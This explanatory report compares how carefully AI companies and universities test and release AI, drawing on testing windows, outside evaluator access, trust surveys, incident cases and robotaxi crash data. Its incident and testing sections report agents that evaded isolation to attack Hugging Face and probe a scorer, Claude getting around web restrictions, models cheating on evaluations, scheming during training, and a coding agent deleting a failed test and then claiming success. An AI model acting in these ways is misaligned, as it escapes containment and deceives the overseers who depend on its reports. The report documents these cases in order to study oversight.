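| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
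| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These testing periods are much shorter than six months, but they haven't shrunk steadily. METR had at least twice as long with o3 as with GPT-4.5, and longer still with GPT-5. Five of the models in the table came out after the EU published its code of practice in July 2025, and of those, only GPT-5 had a testing period close to the code's 20 business days. METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, and its evaluation took three weeks.

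The table includes only models with a published testing time. Amazon has no entries, and Google's only entry is Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, which outside groups could test for "a number of weeks". If companies are more willing to publish long testing times than short ones, the table overstates the typical time.

GPT-4o has the longest testing window in the table, but also one of the worst accounts of rushed testing. OpenAI reportedly invited staff to a launch party before its safety team had run its tests. "We basically failed at the process," a source said, according to Windows Central. The long window and the rushed testing can both be real, because the red-teamers spent those months on a series of early versions, while the safety team had little time left before the launch. We can therefore learn little from the number of days without knowing which version people were testing.

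### Whether shorter testing is less careful

Some tests now take much less time than they did for GPT-4. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published under its earlier name, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests that need some manual work take one to two weeks. Full red-teaming by experts, sometimes with uplift studies, can take several weeks. The institute suggests moving up a tier only when lower-tier tests reveal something concerning or surprising.

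Under this approach, a few days could be enough for a minor update to a model that people have already tested thoroughly. But the institute warns that automated tests have low accuracy and may underestimate what a model can do. Its three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 would barely have been enough for the lightest tier.

Small updates also add up. Ten updates that each make a model 5% more capable would together make it 63% more capable, even though each one might seem too small to need a full evaluation.

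Giving testers more time also has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues point out that company staff have to supervise the testers and that releases may be delayed. A model may also change so much over 20 business days that the testers evaluate something quite different from what the company releases.

Even so, some dangers take a long time to find. According to Windows Central's source, GPT-4's testers discovered dangerous capabilities only after two months. Today's automated tests might have revealed them on the first day. But developers can automate tests only for dangers that somebody has already thought of, so a short testing period is most likely to miss new ones.

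Apollo Research, one of the outside groups that examined Claude Opus 4.6, declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model 12 days after Apollo first received a version of it. This is fairly strong evidence that Apollo had too little time for at least one kind of test. We know about Apollo's decision because Anthropic reported it in the system card, which a less open company might not have done.

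### What testers have to work with

Outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time to test models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model, and the company limits the number of requests. They can reach the limit before they finish a large evaluation, so a week of access may allow much less than a week of testing.

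Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one hacking benchmark would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, which a company like Google could afford but most university groups could not.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks testers get little time and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. If so, testers who speak publicly will tend to be too polite about the companies, and readers can't check what anonymous testers say.

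Companies can also influence what testers publish. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

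In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside reviewers more freedom to publish. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that until at least 5 October both companies still wanted strict control, because they feared that reviewers would reveal trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with reviewers, and that those it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it keeps a right to sign off reports from new reviewers. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, and that reviewers could disclose when it had made large cuts.

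On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which METR had the right to disclose and did. Readers therefore have a well-informed outsider's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

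### Testing during training

Some evaluators now want to start testing long before a model is ready for release, partly because it can do damage before then, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this.

Another reason is that a model's goals may be harder to detect once training is finished. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is mainly about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. If a model hides its goals well, and nobody can follow its reasoning closely enough to notice, tests of the final version will find nothing. The scheming might have been visible halfway through training, before the model learned to hide it or the developer trained away the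 signs. Apollo is very uncertain whether this will happen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Apollo proposes starting with tests of versions saved during training. Outsiders would later inspect the training data and review how the developer responded to each warning sign it saw. That review matters because a developer that keeps retraining a model until the bad behaviour disappears may have taught it to behave well only when someone is watching. All these checks can happen while training continues, so they needn't delay a release.

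The two main objections are that testers would see some of the company's most valuable secrets and that nobody has yet shown they would know what to look for. Apollo accepts both points and suggests starting with old training runs or small slices of data. Apollo also plans to do these assessments itself, so it would benefit if companies adopted the idea.

More time for testing at the end would not solve every problem. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR added that if later models misbehave less, outsiders will need deep access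 to a company's internal systems to tell whether the models have improved or have learned to avoid detection.

Companies have begun to allow some of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. In September, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). It signed agreements with four groups in November.

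One of them is Apollo, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months of work. In a week, the same six people would do less than one and a half person-months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

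### No record for universities

All this evidence compares companies with their own past or with what testers would like. Miclchen's list includes no university releases, and no similar list seems to exist for them.

The main reason is probably that university groups rarely give an unreleased model to outside testers, so there is no pre-release testing period to record. If a group tests its own model and then posts the weights, outsiders usually start testing on the day of release. Most university models would therefore have zero days of outside testing before release, although outsiders can then study the weights for as long as they like. This may be reasonable for a low-risk model.

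Testimony is also lopsided, because a newspaper has good reason to find eight people who will talk about testing at OpenAI and very little reason to ask a doctoral student how long she tested her model. The lack of complaints from university laboratories is therefore weak evidence that their testing is adequate.

### Whom the public trusts

Surveys that compare companies with universities ask people about trust rather than caution. The best-known, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020), surveyed 2,000 American adults online in June 2018. It asked how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the interest of the public, on a four-point scale from "no confidence at all" to "a great deal of confidence".

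Half the respondents had at least "a fair amount" of confidence in university researchers, compared with 44% for tech companies in general, 41% for Amazon, 39% for Google and 18% for Facebook, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* The article presents these figures as confidence in managing AI, but they probably come from the question about developing it, since the 44% for tech companies matches the original paper's result for that question.

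Each person rated only five of 15 organisations, so about 670 people rated each organisation. With samples that size, chance could easily produce a gap of five percentage points. The six-point gap between university researchers and tech companies is only slightly larger, but the 11-point gap between university researchers and Google is much harder to explain by chance.

The comparison is also slightly uneven, because it sets "university researchers", a broad and flattering category, against named companies. Most people have used Google and have heard bad news about Facebook. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about managing AI, respondents trusted each large company less than they trusted "tech companies" as a group. They might likewise trust Stanford less than "university researchers" if asked about it by name.

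The US military scored 49%, almost as much as university researchers. Respondents had not seen test records from either, so they had to rely on their general opinions of soldiers and scientists, and their answers don't show that the military tests AI nearly as carefully as universities do. Baobao Zhang and colleagues published a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers in 2021 that found low trust in militaries, moderate trust in most Western tech companies and high trust in scientific organisations. These researchers know far more about AI than the public does, but most of them have never seen how Amazon or the military tests a system either.

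A group's reputation can be a very poor guide to what it does. In the European drug-trial data described earlier, universities had reported a far smaller share of their results than companies. Anyone relying on general trust in academics would probably have predicted the opposite.

### What experts think of companies

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts. They were US-based authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Among experts at colleges or universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

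One explanation is that academics judge companies more honestly because companies don't pay their salaries. Another is that industry experts know more about what companies do and are reassured by it. Each group may also favour its own side. The results don't show which of these explanations are correct. The comparison also has no matching figure for confidence in universities, so we don't know whether academics think their own laboratories are any better.

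The 39% of company employees who lacked confidence is probably the more informative figure, because employees have reasons to think well of companies. But the question was about US companies in general, so a Google employee who trusts Google and distrusts OpenAI might also have said they lacked confidence.

According to EMARKETER, 55% of all the experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in companies. The expert figure depends heavily on who replied. If we ignore the few experts who worked outside universities and industry, 55% implies that about three-quarters of the rest were at universities. An even split would have given about 50%. Pew didn't weight the expert answers, and says they represent only the people who responded.

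Lahiri's *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* reports a more recent poll, in which CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine prominent figures in AI to act responsibly. None of the nine represented a university, and a majority of respondents distrusted every one of them. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 65% distrusting him. About 75% distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and about the same share distrusted Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who had read the two companies' safety documents, gave Anthropic a clearly higher score than Google DeepMind.

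## Incidents: what went wrong, and how often for the amount of use

News of AI going wrong probably explains some of the public's distrust of companies. It is also the most direct evidence on whether companies cause more harm than universities, which have had incidents too. An investigation of an incident can show which precaution failed, but not how often that precaution works.

| | What happened | Which check failed | What changed |
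|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | Isolation of the agents from each other and from outside systems | Outside researchers investigated, and OpenAI published its own report |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude took unintended actions on real websites | Tests gave Claude live web access, and it worked around restrictions | Anthropic cut live web access in internal evaluations and is changing Claude's training |
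| University of Zurich, 2025 | Researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit | The ethics committee could only advise | The researchers dropped publication, and the university promised stricter review |
| University of Minnesota, 2021 | Researchers sent deliberately flawed code to the Linux project | The ethics board decided that this was not research on people | The researchers withdrew their paper, and Linux developers stopped accepting the university's code |

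### Tests that reached real systems

The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

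At least two things had gone wrong before any agent reached Hugging Face. The barriers between agents had leaked, and nobody had caught the impossible tasks. The attack then went on for several days, which suggests that OpenAI's monitoring was also too slow.

The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they point out. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to have much more access, including complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. Those searches could reveal how often similar behaviour had occurred during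 training.

Researchers also think that better security controls alone won't prevent a repeat as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). If they are right, a careful company would have to limit which tests it runs as well as improve its barriers. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which hardly any university group could afford to do, so the lack of a similar university incident is almost no evidence that universities contain agents better.

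Anthropic's incidents were milder. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around restrictions on what it could reach. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

In one case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and on 18 July Claude submitted a form there saying it might have information about a killing. The police first learned of this 81 days later, in October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, labelled as spam. The harm was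 small because a spam filter that Anthropic had no part in had kept the tip from reaching them.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. It could have done so sooner, because it had known since July that some of its models had attacked real systems from a test that should have been offline. But tests without real websites are less realistic for an agent that will use them.

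Anthropic deserves some credit for searching its own records and reporting what it found. A group that never searched would have nothing to report, so its record would look cleaner.

### Experiments on people who had not agreed

The Zurich researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds. Over several months, they used AI to write more than a thousand comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the AI posed as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, among others. Another AI model read users' posting histories to guess their age, race, politics and other details. The researchers falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent.

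As a precaution, the researchers read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. They admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but told the forum's moderators that the risks were minimal and the findings important.

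An ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. But this advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university said the committee would be stricter in future and would consult online communities before such experiments. Reddit also improved its tools for detecting this kind of activity, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

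OpenAI had used posts from the same forum to test how persuasive its models were. According to the moderators, it worked from a downloaded copy and did not experiment on users without their consent. Here the company chose the more careful method, but this is only one pair of studies. The method was also convenient for OpenAI, which had an agreement to use Reddit's content. And it can't answer quite the same question, because researchers working from a downloaded copy can't see whether the users who wrote the posts would change their minds.

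In the Minnesota case, two researchers sent the Linux project small changes that contained hidden flaws, to find out whether its reviewers would notice. The case did not involve AI, but it is a well-known example of computer scientists putting other people's software at risk for a paper. Linux runs on a large share of the world's servers and phones, so a flaw that got through could have affected many people. The researchers said they had made sure that no flaw got through. The university's ethics board had classed the study as not human research, even though its subjects were the reviewers, who did not know they were taking part.

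When the developers found out about the study in 2021, they stopped accepting code from the university and rechecked hundreds of its earlier contributions. Most of these were fine, so the main harm from the study was that it took up a lot of volunteers' time.

OpenAI and Anthropic lost control of systems during tests, and neither company wanted the result, whereas the university researchers in Zurich and Minnesota did what they had planned to do. The researchers' decisions look worse, but OpenAI's mistake could have done far more damage.

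### The student copy of GPT-2

OpenAI began releasing GPT-2 in stages in February 2019, holding back the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a copy of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

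The company was more cautious than the students in this case. The students defended their release by arguing that other people could easily do the same, and that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. Their release doesn't seem to have done much harm, although they couldn't have been sure of that in August. A few months earlier, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had built nearly the same model but decided not to publish it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere.

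OpenAI's precaution could work only while nobody else was both able and willing to release a similar model. Suppose ten groups can build one, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 65%. When many groups can build a model, the least cautious one largely decides what the public gets, and that group could be a company or a university.

### What incident databases record

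The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near-harm involving AI, offers more than a handful of cases. Most of the reports are news articles. Editors group them by event and list the alleged developer, deployer (whoever put the system to use) and victims. A researcher could use these listings to sort the incidents into company and university cases. The database includes university cases and holds at least two press reports on the Zurich experiment.

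Incident records depend on somebody noticing an event and writing about it. For 81 days, nobody outside Anthropic could have reported the false police tip. If a biased hiring tool rejects a qualified applicant, she will probably never learn that AI was involved, so she can't report it. Journalists also pay far more attention to Google's chatbot than to a university's model.

Open models make it harder to trace responsibility. If a start-up builds an app on a university's model and the app gives dangerous advice, the news will probably name the start-up. The database would then list a company as the deployer and might have no reliable information about the developer.

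Even a well-documented event can be hard to classify. The OECD runs an incident monitor in which AI writes at least some of the text. Its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes Anthropic's earlier incidents to a "malfunction" of its models caused by badly configured test environments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left it connected. Calling this a model malfunction makes it harder to see that people set up the test badly, which is the relevant fact for judging caution.

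How to count incidents is also unclear. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate test runs. These could count as four incidents, or as one because they had the same victim and cause.

### From counts to rates

Suppose a company's chatbot has a billion users and causes 100 incidents in a year, while a university's model has 10,000 users and causes one. The company looks 100 times worse in a list of incidents, but the university's rate is 1,000 times higher, at 100 incidents per million users compared with the company's 0.1.

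The university's rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single incident, and there could easily have been none or two. Statisticians usually describe rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each count for a given average. If the true average were 0.025 incidents a year, the chance of seeing one or more would be only 2.5%, and if it were 5.57, the chance of seeing one or none would also be 2.5%. The 95% range for the average is therefore 0.025 to 5.57 incidents a year among 10,000 users, or about 2.5 to 557 per million.

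The company's 100 incidents give a much narrower range, from 0.08 to 0.12 per million. Even the bottom of the university's range is about 20 times the top of the company's, so in this example the university's model seems to cause more incidents per user.

That conclusion would be wrong if someone had picked the university's model because it had an incident. Suppose 1,000 university groups each have a model with 10,000 users, and only one of them has an incident. Together they have ten million users, so their rate is 0.1 incidents per million users, the same as the company's. Anyone who looked only at the group in the news would overestimate the rate for universities by a factor of 1,000. The Zurich and Minnesota cases have this problem. They are famous because they went wrong, and nobody knows how many similar studies went well.

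A clean record doesn't tell us much about a small project. If the university's model had caused no incidents, the 95% range for its incident rate would still reach 369 per million users. It would need about 37 million users without an incident to bring the top of that range down to the company's 0.1 per million.

The incident rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had compromised systems at three organisations, or about 21 organisations per million runs. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents, or about 0.008 per million. The second rate is roughly 2,500 times lower, although it describes largely the same incidents. The larger total presumably includes many transcripts in which Claude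 had no opportunity to attack anything, so the first rate is a better guide to the risk of running a cybersecurity test, and the second to how often incidents occurred across everything Anthropic searched.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by examining a sample of ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) searched 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents for cases where the agent overstated its success or evaded checks on its work. Severe cases of each appeared in about 2% of sessions. In one of these sessions, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

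A 2% rate means 20,000 cases per million sessions, almost none of which would appear in the news. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the agents that Zhang's organisation, Transluce, uses, so the rate may differ elsewhere. But this method gives both the number of failures and the amount of use, and anyone could apply it to a university's agent as easily as to a company's.

### What crash records allow

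The best public records of harm per use are for driverless cars. Two of the main American operators are Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Zoox, owned by Amazon. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo also voluntarily publishes how far its cars have driven without a human driver, which was 271.3 million miles by June 2026.

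| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

These figures come from Waymo and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The rate for serious crashes is based on only about three crashes, but the distance driven was so large that human drivers would have had about 58. The method used above gives a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Even at the top of that range, Waymo's rate would be about 85% lower than the human rate, so three crashes are enough to show a difference.

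Waymo adjusted the human crash rate before comparing it with its own. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy areas have more crashes. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because the police never hear about an estimated 32% of them. This last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

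A more serious objection is that average human drivers are a low standard. They include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and many drive older cars with fewer safety features. Waymo accepts that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable, but says this is hard because nobody records how many miles sober people drive. Waymo also hasn't driven far enough to show whether its cars kill fewer people. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so at the national rate we would expect only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

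Waymo's figures also come from the company itself, although researchers can download the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, has made a separate estimate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes its review of federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, which included events as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. The researchers judged only 22% of 736 crashes serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers.

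Deciding which crashes a typical person would report involves judgement, but a fairly large error wouldn't reverse the result. If the researchers had missed half of the Waymo crashes they should have counted, its rate would still have been 36% lower. They estimated that Waymo had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, which almost exactly matches Waymo's own estimate.

The results for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found that Waymo had 35% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries. The two figures cover different kinds of crash and different years. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is also very high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. If the true figure for San Francisco were half as high, Waymo's rate would be 80% lower instead of 90%. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo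 had 4% more crashes than human drivers, but the sample was small.

IIHS counted ten reportable crashes for Zoox but could not calculate a crash rate, because Zoox had not published its mileage and federal rules don't require it to. In August 2026, Zoox said it had 3 million miles of real-world driving data, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). That figure can't be used to calculate the rate, because the crashes are from 2021 to 2024 and the mileage runs to 2026.

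Three million miles is also too few to say much about serious injuries. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would be expected to have only 0.6 serious crashes over that distance. Even if Zoox had had none, its 95% range would extend to about 1.2 per million miles, six times the human rate. Zoox would need to drive nearly 18 million miles without a serious crash for the top of that range to fall to the human rate.

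Zoox therefore relies more on prediction. It adds up the estimated risks from its software, vehicles and operations, and compares the total with American crash data for similar roads. Before any safety-relevant change, it checks that the total still meets its target, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). This is a sensible way to decide on a release before much driving data exists, and Zoox has published the method so that others can criticise it. But Zoox makes the estimates itself, and no outside body has certified them.

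Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its driverless robotaxis less than a month before it published its method. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) explains that the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly near an active emergency. Zoox began using the software on public roads on 23 April, about 12 weeks before it filed the recall on 16 July. Waymo has recalled its software several times, including in December 2025, after its cars drove past stopped school buses.

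A recall is evidence both of a fault and of a company acting on it, so the number of recalls is a poor measure of caution. Cars that run the same software also share its faults, so a single mistake can lead to the recall of a whole fleet. It would be more useful to know when the company first learned of a fault, because that would show how long it took to act.

Crash reports need similar care. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a July report of a collision between a passenger car and a stationary Zoox vehicle, with no reported injuries. That crash would add as much to a bare count as one in which a Zoox vehicle hit a pedestrian.

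There are no records this good for chatbots and AI agents. The new laws that require developers to report serious incidents will provide better counts, but not the usage figures needed to calculate rates.

Even the car records can't show whether companies are less careful than universities, because no university runs a driverless fleet close to the size of Waymo's. If a university's research car drove 10,000 miles without an injury crash, that would be very weak evidence of safety, because a human driver with the average injury-crash rate in Waymo's cities would have about a 96% chance of doing the same.
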